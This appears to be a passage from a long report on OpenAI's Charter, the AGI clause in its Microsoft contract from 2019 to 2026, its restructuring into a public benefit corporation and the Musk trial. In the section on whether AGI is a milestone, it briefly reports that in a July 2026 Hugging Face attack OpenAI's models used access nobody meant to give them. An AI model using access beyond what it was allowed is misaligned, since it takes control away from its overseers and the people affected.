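Under the 2018 Charter, OpenAI would stop competing even if no other company had agreed to anything, whereas the shared limits it proposed in November require other companies to join. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that without such limits the more cautious companies fall behind. OpenAI also says there that it wants many companies to succeed and no single winner, which is hard to reconcile with helping one leader to finish first.

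OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the summer pause, but in September it unilaterally stopped training and testing its most capable models again, at what it called a "real competitive cost". That decision is better evidence of restraint than any promise in the Charter. The shared limits remain a proposal. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to any that didn't.

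## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI could define AGI loosely in its Charter because nobody had to apply the definition. But its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, used almost the same wording to help determine who could sell OpenAI's technology and who would be paid for it. Between 2019 and April 2026, OpenAI could have freed itself from important obligations to Microsoft by reaching AGI. The two companies rewrote the AGI terms in 2023 and 2025, then stopped tying those obligations to AGI in 2026.

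### A licence for everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's explanation of the deal. OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power, but building a product to earn it would have meant changing its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could make money from whatever OpenAI invented on the way to AGI, but the deal excluded AGI itself.

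The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It defines AGI much as the Charter does, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a Verge news item. OpenAI's own nonprofit board was to decide when AGI had been reached, which made the clause a simple declaration trigger controlled by one of the two parties. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI as saying that once the board had ruled, AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

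Microsoft accepted the clause partly because it was in a hurry to catch up in AI. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that some of its executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that the company was too far behind to refuse. According to court files described by GeekWire, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected the main financial return to come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, if OpenAI succeeded.

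The exclusion also looked like a small concession for Microsoft. In early 2018 the head of its AI research had told colleagues that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. A buyer who thinks AGI is decades away gives up very little by leaving it out of a licence, while a seller who thinks it may be close keeps something very valuable. Because the two companies disagreed about the date, both could think they had made a good deal. The same disagreement would make it hard for them to agree later that AGI had been achieved.

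### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the contract gained a financial test. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, calls it "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Investors' returns were capped at the time, and Microsoft's share of the maximum was $92 billion. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors put the total for its earliest backers at about $100 billion, according to The Information, as quoted by Willison.

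Under the reported terms, the AI only had to be able to earn $100 billion in profit, a detail lost in the common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit". OpenAI was making losses and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Its board could therefore have declared that it had achieved AGI years before the profits arrived.

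Press accounts also differ on how the test fitted into the contract. Reports from December 2024 present the profits as an extra condition on the original definition. The 2023 agreement would then have made AGI harder to declare, because OpenAI would have needed a system that both outperformed people and could earn the money. Reports from 2025 present "sufficient AGI" as a second way to end Microsoft's exclusive rights, which would have made AGI easier to declare.

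Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, and GeekWire reports that a footnote in a 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had the $92 billion cap rising by 20% a year from 2025. That gives about $110 billion in 2025 and $191 billion in 2028. If the test for AGI followed the cap, as The Decoder's account implies, an AI that qualified as AGI in 2025 might not have qualified three years later.

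The result of a profit test depends on an AI's competitors as well as its abilities, though the test sounds more objective than one about "most economically valuable work". Suppose a system could make $20 billion in profit a year. With no rival, it would reach $100 billion in five years and count as AGI. If competitors matched it after two years and eliminated its profits, it would make only $40 billion and fail the test, although it could do the same work in both cases. OpenAI's board would have had to forecast prices and competition, and Microsoft had the right to approve the method. Microsoft, which stood to lose from the result, could therefore dispute the calculations almost indefinitely.

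### Why neither side could use the clause

By 2025 OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it, and their chief executives took positions that matched those interests. Sam Altman suggested that AGI was close. Satya Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and said the real test would be world GDP growing by 10% a year, which would put AGI at a later stage than almost any published definition does.

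According to Futurism's summary of the *Journal* report, OpenAI's executives considered a much lower bar, declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so the claim would have been hard to reconcile with the 2019 definition. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI early, and that Microsoft could have sued if it did.

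A court would have had very little basis for deciding whether AGI had been reached, because the 2019 definition left as much open as the Charter's and both sides could have hired distinguished experts. A judge would probably have asked the more familiar question of whether OpenAI's board had decided honestly and on reasonable evidence. That would have helped OpenAI, although Microsoft could have replied that the board had an interest in releasing its own company from the contract. Until the dispute was settled, customers could not have been sure that Microsoft was entitled to sell them OpenAI's newest models.

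So the clause mattered mainly as a threat, but Microsoft also had leverage, because the 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over major changes at OpenAI. GeekWire's account of the court files shows that these rights covered OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing that change by the end of 2025. Microsoft withheld its consent and asked for the AGI clause to be removed. The companies also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", but this would only have delayed the dispute, since the new threshold was higher but equally undefined.

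### What the expert panel solved

The two companies announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published its main terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. Microsoft had most feared that OpenAI's board would free the company by its own vote, and the board could no longer do so.

The agreement also lowered the stakes. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A calendar date would therefore take over if the panel never reached a verdict. Two other provisions had no such limit. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Azure would remain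 the exclusive home of its API, until AGI. (An API is the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.)

A lot of money therefore depended on the verdict. OpenAI paid Microsoft a reported 20% of its revenue, which exceeded $20 billion in 2025. If the 20% applied to all of it, OpenAI would owe Microsoft more than $4 billion for each year without a verified AGI, even if revenue stopped growing.

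The announcement devoted hardly more than a sentence to the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose its members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. They also did not explain who would choose the experts or whether a majority would be enough. Altman and Nadella made it clear on a joint podcast that they did not share a definition or timeline. Experts drawn from the camps described earlier, who put AGI anywhere from 2027 to after 2050, would quite likely have disagreed as well.

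The published terms only let the panel check a declaration by OpenAI, so Microsoft apparently could not ask it to meet. This would matter mainly if OpenAI stopped wanting to declare AGI, for example because it feared regulators or because its Charter promises to put safety before competition. The published terms also set no penalty for a failed declaration, so OpenAI might have declared AGI as soon as it had an arguable case and, if the panel refused, tried again with its next model.

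The Forecasting Research Institute's detailed survey question shows what a fuller version might look like. Even with a fuller version, the two companies would have had to let outsiders read confidential results and decide a question involving billions of dollars. More drafting would probably not have made either company comfortable with that. Both had also been playing down the idea of AGI before they relied on it in the October deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months earlier.

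### Amazon, and the end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that their relationship had not changed. According to Microsoft's copy, "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but the definition itself is not given. If the companies had kept the 2019 wording, the panel would have had to judge a system by a sentence that the two companies had been arguing over for years.

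Most of the statement concerned whose computers OpenAI's customers would use, a more immediate problem. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. Microsoft insisted that Azure still had exclusive rights to "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones, so even requests that came through Amazon would have to run on Azure. The companies also had many disagreements about the boundary between a stateless service and an agent that remembers its work, although that boundary is easier to test than AGI.

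Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated within two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites The Information's report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves. The companies published them on 27 April, the same day OpenAI faced Musk in court, according to Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026).

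Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) published, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, but it no longer pays any share.

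Willison and most reports treat the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, adds that there is no longer a panel to rule on AGI or any formal duty for OpenAI to announce it. The published terms do not mention the research rights that the October agreement had linked to the panel's verdict, so those rights may have ended, been given a new end date or stayed the same. If they stayed the same, somebody would still have to decide before the end of 2030 whether AGI had arrived.

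### The same contract in two futures

The table shows two cases. In the first, OpenAI declares AGI in 2028 and the panel verifies it that year. In the second, the panel has not verified AGI by 2035. For the earlier terms, the table uses a declaration by OpenAI's board instead of the panel's verdict.

| Terms | What Microsoft holds | AGI verified in 2028 | AGI not verified by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
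| 2019 and 2023, partly from press reports | Access to new technology | Ends in 2028 for AGI; by one account continues to 2030 | Ends in 2030 |
| October 2025 | Revenue share | Ends in 2028, with payments spread over a longer period | Still running in 2035 |
| October 2025 | Research rights | End in 2028 | End after 2030 |
| October 2025 | Model and product rights | End after 2032, exclusive only until 2028 | End after 2032 |
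| October 2025 | Azure's exclusive right to the API | Ends in 2028 | Still running in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Revenue share | Ends after 2030, or earlier at the cap | The same |
| April 2026 | Model and product licence, non-exclusive | Ends after 2032 | The same |

The row for 2019 and 2023 is the least certain. According to GeekWire's account of the court files, declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models. However, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Both accounts could be right if a declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and left it with ordinary access, but the reports do not confirm this. They also do not give an end date for the revenue share under the earlier terms.

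In October 2025 the revenue share was the part of the deal that depended most on when AGI would arrive, so an investor valuing either company had to choose between conflicting forecasts. Anyone who accepted the AI Futures Project's forecast could expect OpenAI's payments to stop within a few years. The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly an 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2039, in which case OpenAI would still be making payments fourteen years after the deal.

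Since April 2026 the payments have depended on OpenAI's revenue. The Information reported a $38 billion cap on them, according to GeekWire. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after taking in $190 billion. If its revenue doubled every year from $20 billion in 2025, and the cap counted everything paid from January 2026, the payments would stop around the middle of 2028. If revenue stayed at $20 billion a year, OpenAI would have paid $20 billion by the end of 2030 and the cap would make no difference. Investors can disagree about revenue forecasts too, but those forecasts can eventually be checked against OpenAI's accounts.

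In exchange for fixed dates, Microsoft gave up a revenue share that might have run for decades, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end it early by reaching AGI. Fixed dates are also risky, because Microsoft's licence could expire at the end of 2032 just as OpenAI's models become most valuable, or it could cover several years of AGI that the 2019 contract would have kept from Microsoft. The clause was originally meant to stop a single profit-seeking company from controlling AGI. A non-exclusive licence partly serves that purpose, since OpenAI can now sell to Microsoft's rivals, but it gives OpenAI's nonprofit parent no special claim on AGI when it arrives.

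### Microsoft's own attempt

The old contract had also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to the *Journal*'s sources. Nadella told the court in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development". In a 2022 email he had worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft, recalling how IBM had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, write the operating system for its personal computers.

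Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, to reduce this dependence. The Decoder reports that he had trouble reproducing OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that the company was not sharing what the contract required. Microsoft's teams struggled, for example, to understand how OpenAI had trained its models to reason in steps. A company with full access to a finished model may still not know how to make the next one, so the October agreement treated research rights separately from product rights.

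That agreement left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Engineers can measure computing power, so this was one of the few provisions about AGI that the companies could check without arguing over what AGI is.

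In November 2025, less than two weeks after the agreement, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He said it would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and serve particular purposes such as medical diagnosis. Superintelligence is a more distant milestone than AGI, and Nadella had spent the year mocking companies that declared their own AGI milestones.

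Microsoft has also begun to work with Anthropic. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thinks that by agreeing to the April terms, Microsoft and OpenAI partly acknowledged that neither is clearly in the lead any more. His colleague David Berry thinks the new freedom suits Microsoft better, because Microsoft can offer customers whichever models are best while OpenAI has to keep producing them. OpenAI had been buying computing capacity from Google since the summer of 2025, so it was already doing some of what the April terms allowed.

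### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The contract's history fits an argument that the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) made in *AGI is not a milestone*, five months before the panel existed. They argue that a company's declaration of AGI, under any definition, gives nobody else a reason to act differently. The atomic bomb was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project, in their view, because everyone would know when it worked and its effects would be immediate, and they expect neither to be true of AGI.

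Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI won't have immediate economic effects because businesses learn to use inventions slowly, a process called diffusion. Electricity and computing took decades to change the economy because firms had to design products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take a similar time, however capable it becomes. They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. In their view, a very capable AI need not be dangerous as long as people don't give it unsupervised control.

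Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI into three kinds, based on a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests. Tests are easy to run, but a developer can train an AI to pass them without making it useful. Nobody knows how to observe inner workings reliably. The 2019 contract defined AGI by its effects, and Kapoor and Narayanan call it a category error to apply such a definition in a laboratory. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. An expert panel could not have determined from examining a new model whether it met the contract's definition, and would have had to wait until firms had tried to use it.

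A declaration of AGI would have had consequences for at least two businesses because their lawyers had written them into a contract. Contracts can attach consequences to almost anything, and they can use a cut-off that has no natural importance. People legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday, for example, although their judgement doesn't change overnight, and this works because a birth certificate settles the date. So the absence of a sudden jump in AI's abilities would not have made the clause unworkable. A much bigger problem was that there was nothing like a birth certificate to settle when AGI had been reached.

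The evidence so far favours Kapoor and Narayanan on diffusion, since AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Critics can answer that a system able to do most work could also do much of the work needed to adopt it, from writing the software to training the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers. The slow spread of weaker systems cannot settle the matter, because the critics' claim is about systems that did not exist when the evidence was collected.

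The distinction between capability and power looks harder to defend than it did in 2025. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's models used access that nobody had meant to give them. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that better containment would have stopped the models, and that containment is a human choice. But a sufficiently capable system is harder to contain, so capability and power are less independent than their argument requires.

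Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit through recursive self-improvement, because data, computing power and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas would hold it back. They accept that they could be wrong and that the effects could then be sudden, and they want early-warning systems. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace during 2026 is some evidence against their view. It also supports their advice about what to watch, since METR measured the speed of research without deciding whether any model was AGI.

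*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* extends the objection from contracts to the whole field. It identifies six traps in setting research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Microsoft and OpenAI fell into the one it calls the "illusion of consensus", in which people share a word and assume they share a goal. In another, the "goal lottery", people adopt a goal because of incentives or luck when its merits do not justify it. The paper's example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which reduces a set of scientific and social questions to economic value. A third, "generality debt", is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions about what it is for. The paper recommends replacing the single grand goal with several specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

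Supporters of the AGI goal can argue that distant, loosely defined aims have often brought people and money together, and OpenAI did attract both. They can also argue that AGI can be defined more carefully. The paper credits *Levels of AGI*, the Google DeepMind proposal, with avoiding the illusion of consensus by calling for research into where definitions differ. The paper also suggests a unifying goal, if the field needs one, of "supporting and benefiting human beings", which would be even harder to verify than AGI.

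The recommendation to be specific is still the most useful part for anyone drafting a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI followed it in April 2026, when they replaced AGI in their contract with two dates and a sum of money. A research laboratory cannot follow it as easily, because its specific goals may turn out to be wrong long before it reaches its general goal.

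## Who owns OpenAI: capped profit, restructuring and the Musk trial

While OpenAI and Microsoft were arguing over their contract, OpenAI was changing who owned it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit charity with no owners. Since October 2025, a company with ordinary shares has run its business. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors but held only about a quarter of the shares when that company was formed. OpenAI explained each change by saying it needed more money than it had expected.

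### From donations to investors

OpenAI's founders at first thought that progress depended more on a few researchers' ideas than on large computers, which suited a charity's budget. OpenAI (2024) puts its cash donations at $137 million. It also received computing credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who gave $38 million in all, wanted to control it. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that he proposed either taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

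In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash donations it had received. OpenAI was treating AGI as a project that could be budgeted for and completed, although it had no completion date.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI wanted to raise money from investors without giving them an unlimited claim on the profits from AGI. In March 2019 it set up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, set as a multiple of their investment, and any profits above it would go to the nonprofit.

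First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together receive at most a little over $10 billion. Later investors negotiated lower multiples, and Altman said in 2021 that these were down to single digits, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

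The cap made no difference unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. If the $10 million returned 20 times its value, the investor kept all $200 million. If it returned 1,000 times, the investor kept $1 billion and the nonprofit got $9 billion. OpenAI (2019) expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. Investors who doubted this gave up little by accepting a cap.

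The cap could also become less useful the longer AGI took. Microsoft's cap was reportedly $92 billion, growing by 20% a year. If unused, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2040 and more than $10 trillion in 2050, the median date for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. If AGI came that late, there might be nothing left for the nonprofit.

OpenAI also tried to keep financial interests away from important decisions. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The same board could declare that AGI had been achieved under the contract with Microsoft.

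In 2019 OpenAI planned to concentrate on research and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. OpenAI later explained that by 2020, to raise more money, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product. Investors had accepted a cap on their profits, but they still wanted evidence that OpenAI would make a profit.

### The board dismisses Altman

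On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, resigned the same day. Altman returned on 22 November, after pressure from employees and investors and talks mediated by Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

The legal design let the board dismiss Altman without anyone's permission, but it could not make staff stay or investors keep funding the company. OpenAI had offered employees "startup-like equity" in 2019 because it needed to recruit them, and by 2023 that equity gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back, since he raised the company's money. The board would probably have been in a stronger position if OpenAI had already raised all the money it needed. But nobody knew how many more funding rounds it would take to reach AGI, so OpenAI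 still needed its investors.

The episode only partly tests whether a board can put a mission ahead of profit, because the complaints about Altman went beyond that conflict. Employees had complained about his handling of safety and commercial products, but there were also allegations of lying and abusive behaviour. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had had a clearer case or explained it better. Even so, it had formal control and held out for only five days against people who could take their work and money elsewhere.

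### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive some of the shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science, while the new company controlled the business. Delaware's Department of Justice says this first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit side.

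OpenAI gave two main reasons for restructuring. Rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors willing to provide that much money wanted "conventional equity". The old structure also did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. OpenAI added that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". According to Fortune (2024), the financial exceptions for AGI were likely to change along with the limits on returns.

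If the mission is to build one system, investors' claims can end when that system exists. The new description makes the mission a continuous objective, so there is no obvious time to hand the rest of the profits to the public.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes the revised plan as taking Altman only part of the way to separating the company from the nonprofit. OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps. In a letter to staff, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that capped profit had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

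The argument that a profit cap makes less sense when several companies compete has some merit. A single company that owned AGI might make extraordinary profits, and a cap would stop its investors from keeping them all. Competition should lower prices and profits, leaving less to cap. Investors can also choose a rival without a cap. Suppose an investment has a 5% chance of returning 50 times its value and otherwise returns nothing. On average, it returns 2.5 times the money invested. Capping the return at 10 times reduces that average to half the money invested, so no sensible investor would buy it.

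But if competition did keep profits low, the caps would rarely apply, and investors would have little reason to mind them. Investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests they still thought enormous profits were possible, the case the caps were meant for.

### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Later funding diluted the foundation's and Microsoft's stakes to less than a quarter each.

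The attorneys general made their consent depend on several conditions, most of which appear in an agreement signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it keeps a special class of shares. Only the foundation's own board can decide to give those shares up.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.
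- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company. At least one more foundation director had to leave the company's board within a year.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

None of these conditions expires when AGI arrives, so the foundation's control doesn't depend on a forecast or definition of AGI. That makes it sturdier than the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract.

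Critics doubt that the foundation will use its control. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control is "illusory", because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that the two boards were almost identical at the start. Only the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Directors who approve a decision at the company are unlikely to overrule it at the foundation.

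The foundation's board includes people with relevant expertise, such as Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. California also requires anyone on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to the mission. Kolter's committee is probably the more useful safeguard, because it has a specific power and its chair has no vote at the company.

### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit exchanged everything above the caps for a fixed share of the company. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive from different total payouts, assuming the caps of all investors and employees added up to $300 billion and ignoring later dilution and any extra shares.

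| Total paid out over time | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $700 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares until the total reaches about $405 billion, and much worse after that. The exchange should appeal to someone who thinks AGI is distant or will be an ordinary product, but someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it will be hugely profitable should think the nonprofit sold its claim too cheaply. At the time, OpenAI's leaders were telling the public that AGI was close, so by their own forecast the claim they were ending was very valuable.

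The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and possibly over $500 billion. Delaware's attorney general hired a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, and California's consent relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Any valuation of the deal, including an adviser's, depends on a guess about AGI, because there was no market price for profits from a technology that did not yet exist.

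OpenAI's best reply is that its nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", as board chair Bret Taylor wrote (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit plans to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the profit caps, it might have received nothing until after AGI, when it would be too late to pay for preparations.

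The foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion at the time, so with the same number of shares it would have to pass $5 trillion by October 2040. The warrant gives back a little of what the nonprofit would have received under the caps, but on a fixed date. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about AGI, the warrant will probably expire before the profits it was meant to share are made.

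### The Musk trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He argued that his $38 million had created a charitable trust, meaning OpenAI had accepted the money for a particular charitable purpose and had to use it for that. He said Altman and Brockman had broken the trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. These were three of his dozens of claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had them tried early because of their importance to the public, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

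OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he had failed to get control. Its lawyers said his donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reports. Musk's motives were open to question, since he had founded a for-profit rival, xAI, in 2023 and led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets in 2025. But his case was strong enough that in January 2026 the judge refused OpenAI's request to decide it without a trial, according to Law360.

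The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks, with more than 20 witnesses. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that she said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss "on the spot". The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

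Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that jurors had to answer only two of the eight questions on their form. They did not rule on whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accepted that the verdict left open whether his clients had stayed true to the mission.

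The law allowed three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. For the claims against OpenAI, the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. Musk said that he understood the full extent of the change at OpenAI only in 2023, but the jury found that he knew enough to sue years before that. By August 2021 OpenAI had created the capped-profit company, taken $1 billion from Microsoft and released a product.

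Such a time limit is awkward for a mission that has no date. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in steps over ten years, and could describe each step as a means to an AGI that did not yet exist. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to prove that the new company was more than a way to fund research, but a donor who waited for clearer evidence risked losing the right to sue. This is a reason to leave enforcement to attorneys general, who can monitor a charity continuously and don't have to show that they were misled. The California attorney general's agreement with OpenAI expressly preserves all his rights.

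Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyer planned to ask permission to appeal before the remaining claims were resolved. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. xAI has a separate appeal in the same court, but it concerns trade secrets and would not settle what happened to the charity.

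### Whether the need for money explains the changes

OpenAI's argument about capital is partly right. Donors were never likely to provide $10 billion for a research laboratory, and the later sums were far larger. SoftBank made $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). If OpenAI had refused, it might have fallen behind rivals with fewer constraints. An organisation that believes it must be at the frontier to influence AGI would count falling behind as a failure of its mission.

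The argument is weaker as a defence of everything OpenAI did. In December 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control as well as the caps. It then kept the nonprofit in control because of the attorneys general, and investors invested anyway. By the time of the trial the company was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So OpenAI did not have to end the nonprofit's control, the part of the plan that was worst for the mission, to meet investors' demands.

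The need for new money does not fully explain why OpenAI removed the caps on earlier investors' returns. Those investors had already put in their money on the agreed terms, and OpenAI could in principle have offered uncapped shares only to newcomers. But Microsoft had the right to approve a restructuring and was unlikely to agree to be the only large shareholder with a cap. OpenAI therefore removed these caps more because of Microsoft's bargaining power than because of the cost of AGI.

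The purpose of the money also changed. The $10 billion estimate from 2019 was for building AGI. In his 2025 letter, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services available to everyone. Defining the mission this way left no clear limit on how much capital OpenAI could need, because a laboratory can finish building a system but there is always more demand to serve.

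Critics who call the mission an excuse can also cite evidence from the trial. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, but he had written in his journal about how he might make $1 billion. His stake is now worth roughly $30 billion. The journal does not prove bad faith, because people can want to get rich and still be right that a project needs capital. The court never ruled on the question.

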